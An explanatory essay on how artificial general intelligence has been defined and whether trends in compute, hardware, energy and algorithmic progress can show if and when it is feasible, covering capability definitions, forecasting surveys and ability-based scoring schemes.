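# Defining artificial general intelligence, and whether hardware and energy trends can show if and when it is feasible

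## What the question asks and which quantities it involves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human breadth and level of ability. Some researchers hold that physics and cost rule it out. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, for example, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that the chips AI runs on have nearly stopped improving. Others look at the same trends in chips, electricity and spending and conclude that AGI is a few years away.

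### Where the term came from

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 draft paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland on how new technologies might set off an arms race. Gubrud wanted a term for machines that could replace people throughout industry and war, from running a mine to planning a battle. Such a system would match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed and would reason with general knowledge, but it would not have to copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud focused on replacing people because a state whose arms factories ran without them could rearm without waiting for tired or reluctant workers.

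Gubrud's paper also contains an early argument from hardware trends. Citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, Gubrud wrote that, according to "simple extrapolations of the growth of computer power", computers would match human brains, for the same cost, within a few decades. This style of argument is therefore as old as the term "artificial general intelligence". From the start, its weakness has been that extrapolating computer power doesn't show whether a computer as powerful as a brain could do what a brain does.

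The phrase spread by another route. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" instead, and the book came out under that name in the mid-2000s. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) dates the suggestion to 2001 and reports that the term caught on in online forums. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

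The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes AGI as the rallying term of a small group of researchers who held on to the field's old ambition through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when interest and funding had dried up. Goertzel told Musser that people who talked then about building thinking machines were seen as cranks. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a new term because they saw two problems with the older one, "strong AI". It implied that all other AI was "weak", which seemed an unfair description of a chess program like Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used it for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. "General" avoided both problems and recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

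Goertzel also conceded that no real system will ever be totally general. If generality comes in degrees, anyone forecasting AGI has to choose how much generality is enough, and the computing power needed will depend on that choice.

### In principle, in practice, and when

"Will AGI happen?" can mean at least three things. Someone may be asking whether AGI is feasible in principle, meaning that the laws of physics and computation allow it, regardless of cost or date. They may be asking whether it is feasible in practice, with resources that people could assemble. Or they may want a timeline, which is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AGI by some stated definition will exist.

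People have made these different kinds of claims since the start of the field, and *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) includes two early ones. In 1955 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, but he attached no date or cost. In 1958 Herbert Simon gave a vague timeline, telling an audience that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". The following decades weakened Simon's forecast but gave no evidence for or against McCarthy's conjecture.

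Feasibility in practice lies between possibility in principle and actual arrival. Physics might permit a machine that needs more electricity than the world generates. And even if companies could assemble everything AGI requires, they might not do it, because investors can withdraw funding and governments can forbid the project. So knowing that AGI is feasible in practice would not tell us when it will arrive. If AGI is impossible in principle, then it is infeasible in practice and will never arrive, but a late arrival, or none, would not show that it was impossible.

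A November 2026 article shows how easily the question of when AGI will arrive can be confused with whether it is possible. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) calls the expectation of AGI soon "baseless". It criticises *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which, according to Hattiangadi and colleagues, predicts that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and that progress will then accelerate sharply. They reply that progress could stall because of problems with model design, hardware, data or training environments, or for lack of a breakthrough in cognitive science. These are reasons to doubt the predicted date, but they don't show that AGI is impossible in principle.

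A team could have a workable method for achieving AGI but lack the hardware to carry it out. The critics are therefore mistaken when they also argue that no one really knows how to achieve AGI, since anyone who knew would already have done it. Whether any team is in that position depends partly on how much computation its method needs and how much the available hardware can provide.

### The computing terms and how they fit together

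The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that need not be whole. FLOP/s is the rate per second. (The two are easy to confuse, and some writers use "FLOPS" for both.)

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a computer repeatedly feeds it examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes, and it affects whether anyone can produce a given system. Inference compute is the FLOP used to run the finished model. It determines how many copies people can run, how long each copy can work on a problem, and whether it costs less than a person doing the same job. A model could be feasible to train but too expensive to use for most work. It would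 then count as AGI under some definitions but not others.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. It rises when chips get faster at the same price, and equally when they get cheaper at the same speed. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, thanks to better methods or data. If researchers find a way to reach the same test score with half the FLOP, every chip they own has in effect doubled in value for that purpose. Effective compute puts the two sorts of improvement on one scale:

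E = S × P × T × A

Here S is spending on training hardware, in dollars; P is price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar; T is training time, in seconds; and A is the algorithmic gain since a base year, a pure number that equals 1 in that year. The dollars and seconds cancel, which leaves E in FLOP. E is the amount of computing needed to match the result using the base year's methods. The first three factors multiply to give the physical compute. They correspond to the sources of growth in *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the research group Epoch AI: more chips working in parallel, longer training runs, and better and cheaper chips.

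Because the factors multiply, if P never improves again, E still grows as fast as S, T and A together allow. So even if chips have stopped improving, that alone cannot settle the question. Limits on the other three factors would also be needed. Some such limits are plausible. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, and rivals with newer chips and methods would overtake a company that stretched one training run over a decade.

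In the identity, P must be based on the speed that chips achieve in a real training run. This is lower than the rated speed that manufacturers publish, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The achieved speed is the rated speed multiplied by a utilisation u between 0 and 1. In Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, Dan Fu, who leads a team at that company writing low-level software for such chips, replies to pessimism about hardware by pointing out how small u often is. Fu and Dettmers could both be right, since Dettmers's case is mainly about the chips and Fu's is partly about how well people use them. But because u can't exceed 1, better utilisation can raise P by a factor of at most 1/u.

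Energy does not appear in the identity at all. It comes in as a ceiling. If the hardware performs e FLOP/s for each watt it draws, and the site can supply W watts, then

S × P ≤ e × W

where P is again the achieved speed per dollar. Once a company reaches this ceiling, buying more chips of the same kind gains it nothing. It has to find more power or more efficient hardware. A shortage of chips works in a similar way, as a limit on how much hardware money can buy at any price.

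A is the hardest factor to determine. Its value depends on which capability is held fixed, since a method that saves a great deal of computing on one task may save little on another. And because A compares how much computing the old and new methods need for the same result, it is undefined if the old methods could not have produced that result with any amount of computing.

### What an argument from trends has to show

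Let R, the compute requirement, be the amount of effective compute assumed to be enough to produce AGI, measured in the same base year's terms as E. Nobody knows R or the future values of E. The most anyone can offer is a plausible range for each, from Rmin to Rmax for the requirement and from Emin(t) to Emax(t) for the supply at date t.

To show that AGI will not exist by date t, one has to show that

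Emax(t) < Rmin

that is, the highest plausible supply falls short of the lowest plausible requirement. It isn't enough that the expected supply falls short of the expected requirement. Emax has to allow for generous spending and for algorithmic gains at the top of the plausible range, so a pessimist who examines only chips and power stations has bounded the physical part of E and left A free. The claim that AGI will never happen is stronger again. It requires the inequality to hold at every future date, and so it requires a permanent ceiling on supply.

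To show that AGI will exist by date t, one has to show that

Emin(t) > Rmax

and then something further, that the compute really does turn into the capability. R is an amount *assumed* to be enough. The assumption could be false because suitable training data runs out, or because AGI depends on an idea that no quantity of computing can replace. An optimist also has to assume that people will actually use the compute to build such a system. The pessimist needs none of this, since a project that lacks the necessary compute fails whatever else is true.

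The conceptual bottlenecks that Hattiangadi and colleagues describe bear on that further step, and their objection is fair there, since rising compute does not by itself show that the missing ideas will be found. But they draw a much stronger conclusion, that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe must be "vanishingly slim", largely because the case for AGI soon is speculative. A gap in the argument for AGI by some date does not show that AGI will fail to arrive by then. Showing that would take a separate argument, either through the first inequality or through evidence that a particular bottleneck will hold.

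Where the two ranges overlap, neither side has a proof, so the reasonable answer is a probability. Forecasters can put a distribution on R and another on E(t), calculate the chance that supply has passed the requirement by each date, and then lower that figure to account for the chance that compute alone isn't enough. The "biological anchors" forecast, which estimates R partly by comparison with the human brain, is the best-known example.

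How much an error in R matters depends on the speed of growth. If effective compute starts at E₀ and grows by a factor g every year, it reaches R after

n = log(R/E₀) / log g

years. An estimate of R that is wrong by a factor of k therefore moves the date by log k / log g years. Suppose that E doubles annually and that someone has set R eight times too low. The forecast date is then three years early. If E doubles only once a decade, the same mistake costs thirty years. This is why a slowdown in hardware or spending matters even to people who think AGI clearly feasible: it delays the expected date, and it also spreads the existing uncertainty about R over a much longer stretch of time.

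R has no value until someone defines AGI. In *The End of GPU Scaling*, an episode of FirstMark's podcast, Dettmers and Fu discussed what the term means before either made a case about hardware. Definitions vary widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots; on that view, supply passed R years ago. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less text and use far less computing than today's models. By that standard, a company that reached human-level performance through sheer quantity of computing would not have built a truly intelligent system. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a definition from a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which AGI means systems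 that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. The FLOP needed for that would depend on prices, competitors and customers as much as on the systems themselves.

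## Definitions by what a system can do

AI companies mostly define AGI by a range of tasks and a standard of performance, and leave open how the system works inside. To forecast AGI from one of these definitions, forecasters must first settle which tasks it covers, whether those include physical tasks, which humans the system must match, and whether cost matters. People who make public claims about AGI often skip this step. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that when Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition or a test.

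### Work that people pay for

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of occupations, the hours people work or the wages they earn. It also doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, and outperforming the average bookkeeper is much easier than outperforming the best one. The definition sets no limit on cost, so a system could meet it even if running the system cost far more than employing people to do the same work.

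The wording doesn't exclude physical jobs, which are part of the economy. But a system that does no physical work could still qualify if it outperformed people at enough of the rest. If physical jobs make up a share p of all valuable work, the system has to outperform people at more than 0.5/(1 − p) of the non-physical work. That is more than five-sixths of it if p is 40%, and impossible if p is 50% or more.

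OpenAI also defines AGI more loosely in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had proposed a similar standard in 2005, an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes two versions. In the first, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. In the second, people need only be able to automate those jobs completely, whether or not they do. Nilsson revised the test partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

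This is a problem for OpenAI's definition too. Once machines do bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeeping stops being very valuable, and high wages increasingly go to work that machines can't do. A system could outperform people at most of the work that was valuable in 2018 and still fall short on the work that is valuable when the system arrives. A forecaster can avoid this by using a list of jobs from a fixed date.

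Nilsson's test compares machines with the people who ordinarily do each job and sets no limit on cost. It clearly includes physical work, since the sample jobs in his lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner as well as computer programmer and financial examiner. MIRI suggested making the test concrete with a vocational exam for each job, like the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. It conceded that this was a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass all the exams.

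### A grid of breadth and performance

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions, including OpenAI's. They objected that economic value may not capture everything people mean by intelligence, such as artistic creativity, and that legal or social obstacles might prevent a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. They proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. One axis is breadth, which separates narrow systems, limited to a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general systems, which cover a wide range of non-physical tasks. The other axis is performance.

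| Level | Standard of performance | Example of a narrow system | General systems as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small tasks through a website |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
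| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | none |

Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" best fits most earlier ideas of AGI. A system at that level does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The word "skilled" raises the standard, because the comparison for each task is only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. No individual human would come close to qualifying, since a median nurse, for example, isn't also a median tax lawyer. "Human level" here therefore means the combined skills of a great many people.

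Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks for their grid, but they require that the tasks include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They also leave open how many tasks a system has to pass. Their basic rule requires "most", but they expect the right figure to be a very high percentage, though probably not 100. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 60% of tasks would therefore be a Competent AGI under the basic rule but fall well short under the higher threshold they expect. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers try to define the range of tasks more precisely with a taxonomy of human cognition.

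A system's place in the grid doesn't depend on its cost or on whether anyone actually uses it. Demonstrating the ability is enough, because if use were required, legal and social obstacles would help decide whether AGI exists. That is sensible if the aim is to measure technology. But a demonstration would count however expensive it was, so years could pass between the first AGI in this sense and the first one that anybody can afford to use.

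Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions on the grid. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that leading language models such as GPT-4 were already AGI, a standard that corresponds to Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues thought OpenAI's definition better matches Exceptional AGI, which requires performance at the 99th percentile. That is a demanding reading of "outperform humans". The phrase could also reasonably mean outperforming the typical worker, which would put the definition close to Competent.

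### From ordinary people to Einstein

Legg, who helped to design the grid, has also described a simpler scale, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. A minimal AGI can do the mental work that most people ordinarily manage. A full AGI can do anything the human mind can, including rare feats such as devising a scientific theory or composing a symphony. Superintelligence goes beyond full AGI. Neither kind of AGI has to meet a cost limit or do physical work.

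Minimal AGI seems to demand less than the "Competent" level. It wouldn't have to read X-rays or draft patents, because most people never do. But it would have to do the ordinary things that almost everyone can do, and a system that excels at mathematics could still fail at one of those.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, uses the term AGI for something closer to Legg's full AGI. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, not just high scores on narrow tests. To test for this, Hassabis has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. The cut-off is necessary because an ordinary model's training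 text already describes the theory.

A system with a 1911 cut-off would start with two of the main ingredients of general relativity, the theory it is supposed to find. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account, describes a version with a 1901 cut-off, in which the system must reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity.

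As a standard for AGI, the test compares a system with Einstein. Practically every human would fail it, so failure can't show that a system lacks the general intelligence ordinary people have. Passing wouldn't prove breadth either. In 1958, as MIRI recounts, Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Engineers later built machines that beat the best players but could do little else. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version, in which an AI system has to rediscover known scientific breakthroughs independently. Rediscovering several unrelated breakthroughs would be better evidence of breadth than rediscovering one, but it would still be evidence only about science.

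A few people have tried to build models for such tests. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises a report on them in *Nature*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model on text from before 1900 and then described to it some physical observations of the period. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed and imitated the phrasing of old physics texts.

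Nick Levine and colleagues found a different problem with a model whose knowledge was supposed to end in 1930. It sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, because later text got into its training data. The dates on historical documents are unreliable, and digitisation adds more errors. A success would therefore be hard to trust. Failures are weak evidence too, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a historical model is weaker at everything, including originality.

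Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that the obstacle is more fundamental than a shortage of old books. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes between deducing results from premises, generalising from many observations, and inventing a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling. Zahavy says a language model could plausibly have worked out the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's premises, but is "structurally incapable" of coming up with those premises.

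An experiment that 张 describes gives this some support. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravitation. It produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. But in May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced small new abstractions. The system also drew heavily on ideas already in the literature. So "structurally incapable" looks too strong as a claim about invention in general, though introducing a helpful abstraction in a proof is a much smaller achievement than inventing general relativity.

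### Whether physical tasks belong in the definition

Dettmers holds that a definition of AGI without physical tasks is incomplete. Nilsson's example of a housekeeping cleaner also involves physical work, as does the "coffee test", in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar American house and work out how to make coffee. Gubrud's original idea of AGI included physical work too. If AGI matters because it might replace human labour, it would be odd for a definition to leave out cleaning, nursing and building.

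Most laboratory definitions still focus on cognitive work. Morris and colleagues argue that physical ability makes a system more general but shouldn't be a requirement. They note that robotics seemed to lag behind other kinds of AI, but accept that a system might need experience of the physical world to do well at some cognitive tasks. In that case, having a body would be part of one route to AGI, but the definition wouldn't require it. They doubt that OpenAI meant its definition to include robots, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. People who become paralysed remain generally intelligent, which is another argument against requiring physical ability.

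The argument from paralysis is a good reason to leave muscles and joints out of a definition of general intelligence, but a weaker reason to leave out the skill of using them. Suppose a person can cook dinner in a strange kitchen by steering a robot remotely, and an AI system in control of the same robot can't. The robot's hands are evidently good enough, so the AI system lacks some mixture of perception, planning and control. It is hard to see why all of that should fall outside cognition. A cognitive definition may therefore have to include part of what people call physical ability.

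Forecasts need to distinguish between the cognitive and physical definitions of AGI. Effective compute measures arithmetic, but a machine that replaces roofers also needs motors, sensors and practice with real roofs. Compute could grow as optimists expect, and a lack of good robots could still delay AGI in the physical sense. A convincing argument that robots will stay clumsy for decades would not show that AGI in the cognitive sense is far off.

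### A definition with money attached

OpenAI and Microsoft made a contract depend on a vague definition of AGI. In 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through the companies' statements and press reports.

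A 2023 agreement, whose details *The Information* reported in December 2024, defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled. The definition takes cost into account, since profit is what remains after expenses, but it doesn't mention tasks or humans. A very successful advertising system with no general ability could therefore meet it, while a system with every human skill could fail to meet it if competitors sold the same thing cheaply.

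In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The terms Willison quotes include no criterion for the panel to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed.

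Two months later, after seven years, the two companies dropped the definition of AGI in favour of calendar dates. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that it would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about progress to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports this outright.

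### How wording moved a forecast

Forecasters can give very different dates even for definitions that look almost equivalent. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about two milestones: "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor", when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The researchers were to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

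The two milestones, high-level machine intelligence and full automation, have nearly the same criteria for tasks, humans, cost and physical work. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the survey put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

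A difference in the compute requirement R can't plausibly explain a gap of 69 years. If effective compute doubled every year, automating all occupations would have to take 2⁶⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁰) times as much compute as automating all tasks. More likely, the two questions led people to think differently. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and had to name one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Imagining a whole job may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't. Whatever the cause, the choice of which date to quote as "what AI researchers think" changes the forecast by several decades.

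### Where the dates stand now

These medians are now old, and the researchers who gave them were too cautious about nearer events. According to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, AI experts in 2023 didn't expect AI to manage simple Python programming until 2025, though it could probably already do so when they answered. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. These forecasts were short-range, so the results are a reason to move the old dates earlier but don't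 show by how much.

Forecasts from company leaders also show why readers learn little from the date alone. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, began an answer about human-level AI with "It depends on the thresholds". He thought that within two or three years a model might seem like a well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. In January 2025, as Kanchwala notes, he again gave two to three years, but for a far higher standard, AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks".

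Hassabis's forecast has shortened too. 程 reports that for a long time it was at least five to ten years. Kanchwala puts it at three to five years in early 2026, but adds that other outlets give longer figures for the same period. By October 2026 it was two to three years. Part of that last change comes from the passing of time. The early 2026 forecast implied a date between 2029 and 2031, and the October forecast implied one between late 2028 and late 2029, so the near end of the range hardly moved and the far end came forward by more than a year.

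In an earlier interview, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Hassabis's forecast is for the full range of human cognition, a higher standard than minimal AGI. In the earlier interview, The Decoder reports, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If he still expects that interval and minimal AGI arrives in 2027, full AGI would come between 2030 and 2033, later than Hassabis's entire range.

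## Definitions by mental abilities and by speed of learning

A list of jobs or tasks goes out of date as the economy changes. Similarly, psychologists can't test a school-leaver on every job they might one day do, so they test abilities that many tasks draw on, such as memory and reasoning. Some AI researchers likewise define AGI as a machine with the full set of human mental abilities. Others focus more on how quickly a system can learn to do something new than on what it can already do.

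### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, describe AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To make this definition testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another. Factor analysis groups such tests, and psychologists attribute each group to a shared ability.

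CHC arranges these abilities in three layers. General intelligence (*g*) is at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing are in the middle, and narrow abilities such as recalling a short list in order are at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones in a standard version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, and rearranged the rest into ten domains. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 counts as an AGI.

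Each domain's points are divided among narrow abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. In one question about what other people know, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know this. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer the rule from feedback on each move. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, with half marks for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

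| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
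| Long-term memory storage | keeping what one has just learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Handling images and sound, for which GPT-4 scored nothing, accounts for 12 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Mathematics and reasoning account for another 13. Neither model scored anything on long-term memory storage, where a typical test is to summarise the ending of a story that the user shared the day before. Developers freeze a model's parameters after training, so each new conversation starts from the same point. Users can compensate for this by giving the model a very long text to work from, but Hendrycks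 and colleagues regard that as using working memory as a substitute for long-term memory. They argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a single educated person as their standard, whereas "Competent AGI" in the Google DeepMind grid requires the pooled skills of many specialists. A system with 100 points might be unable to do specialist work, and one could lose points for having no sense of rhythm even if it did most office jobs very well. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a person would need more than a college degree to get full marks, since that requires proficiency at everything on the list.

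They also specified tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Because a developer could train a model on the questions in a public test, they usually treat success on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient for earning the points. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a system can do each task, and two careful graders could reach different totals.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' official page for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although companies had released much stronger models by then. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, with software that let it work as an agent. He doubted that it would reach 100.

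### The trouble with averaging

Because the total is a sum, a system can make up for having no memory by being good at mathematics. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that real abilities don't work like that. Reasoning draws on working memory, and learning is of little use to someone who can't retain anything. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with the generalized mean. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

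M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

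Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90. At p = 0.5, the square roots of the scores are nine 10s and a 0, which average 9, and squaring that gives 81. At p = 0.1, the mean is about 35. The geometric mean is 0 because one score is 0, and the mean is also 0 for every negative p. The same ten scores can therefore put the system 90% of the way to AGI or at 0%, depending on which mean is used.

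Fourati doesn't pick one exponent, and instead averages over a range of them:

C = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The system with one missing domain gets a coherence score C of about 36. GPT-4 gets 7 and GPT-5 gets 24. (Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58 for GPT-5, a point above the published total.)

These numbers are less solid than they look because they depend on how zeros are handled. Fourati raises any score of 0 to one-millionth of full marks to avoid dividing by zero. This floor makes the geometric mean in the example 25 instead of 0, and a floor of one-thousandth would make it 50. No memory test could measure the difference between the two floors, yet choosing the higher one doubles the result. Without a floor, GPT-5's reported geometric mean of 16 would also be 0.

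Fourati offers some outside support for C by showing that it is close to the same models' scores on hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 got roughly 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 got about 6% on another test. This is weak evidence, because a model's benchmark score depends on how hard the designers made the questions. There is no reason to expect 24% on one scale to mean the same as 18% on another.

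Still, the basic objection is right, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it. They say a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. The dispute is also smaller than it seems, because no domain can score above 100, so each of these means equals 100 only when all ten domains do. The choice of mean therefore doesn't affect what counts as AGI, but it does affect how close a system appears to be and any threshold set below 100.

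*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses such a threshold. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model that scores more than 95 points by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system with full points for every other ability could score more than 95 with little more than half the points for memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps, but think memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024.

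The choice of mean can also change the projected date for a score of 100. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through their total scores reaches 100 in early 2029, while a line through their coherence scores reaches it in mid-2036. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, but the seven-year difference comes entirely from the averaging method.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

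The taxonomy in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also has ten parts, but different ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Because the DeepMind researchers drew on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as intelligence testing, attention and metacognition have their own headings, and mathematics is just one subject in which a system might solve problems.

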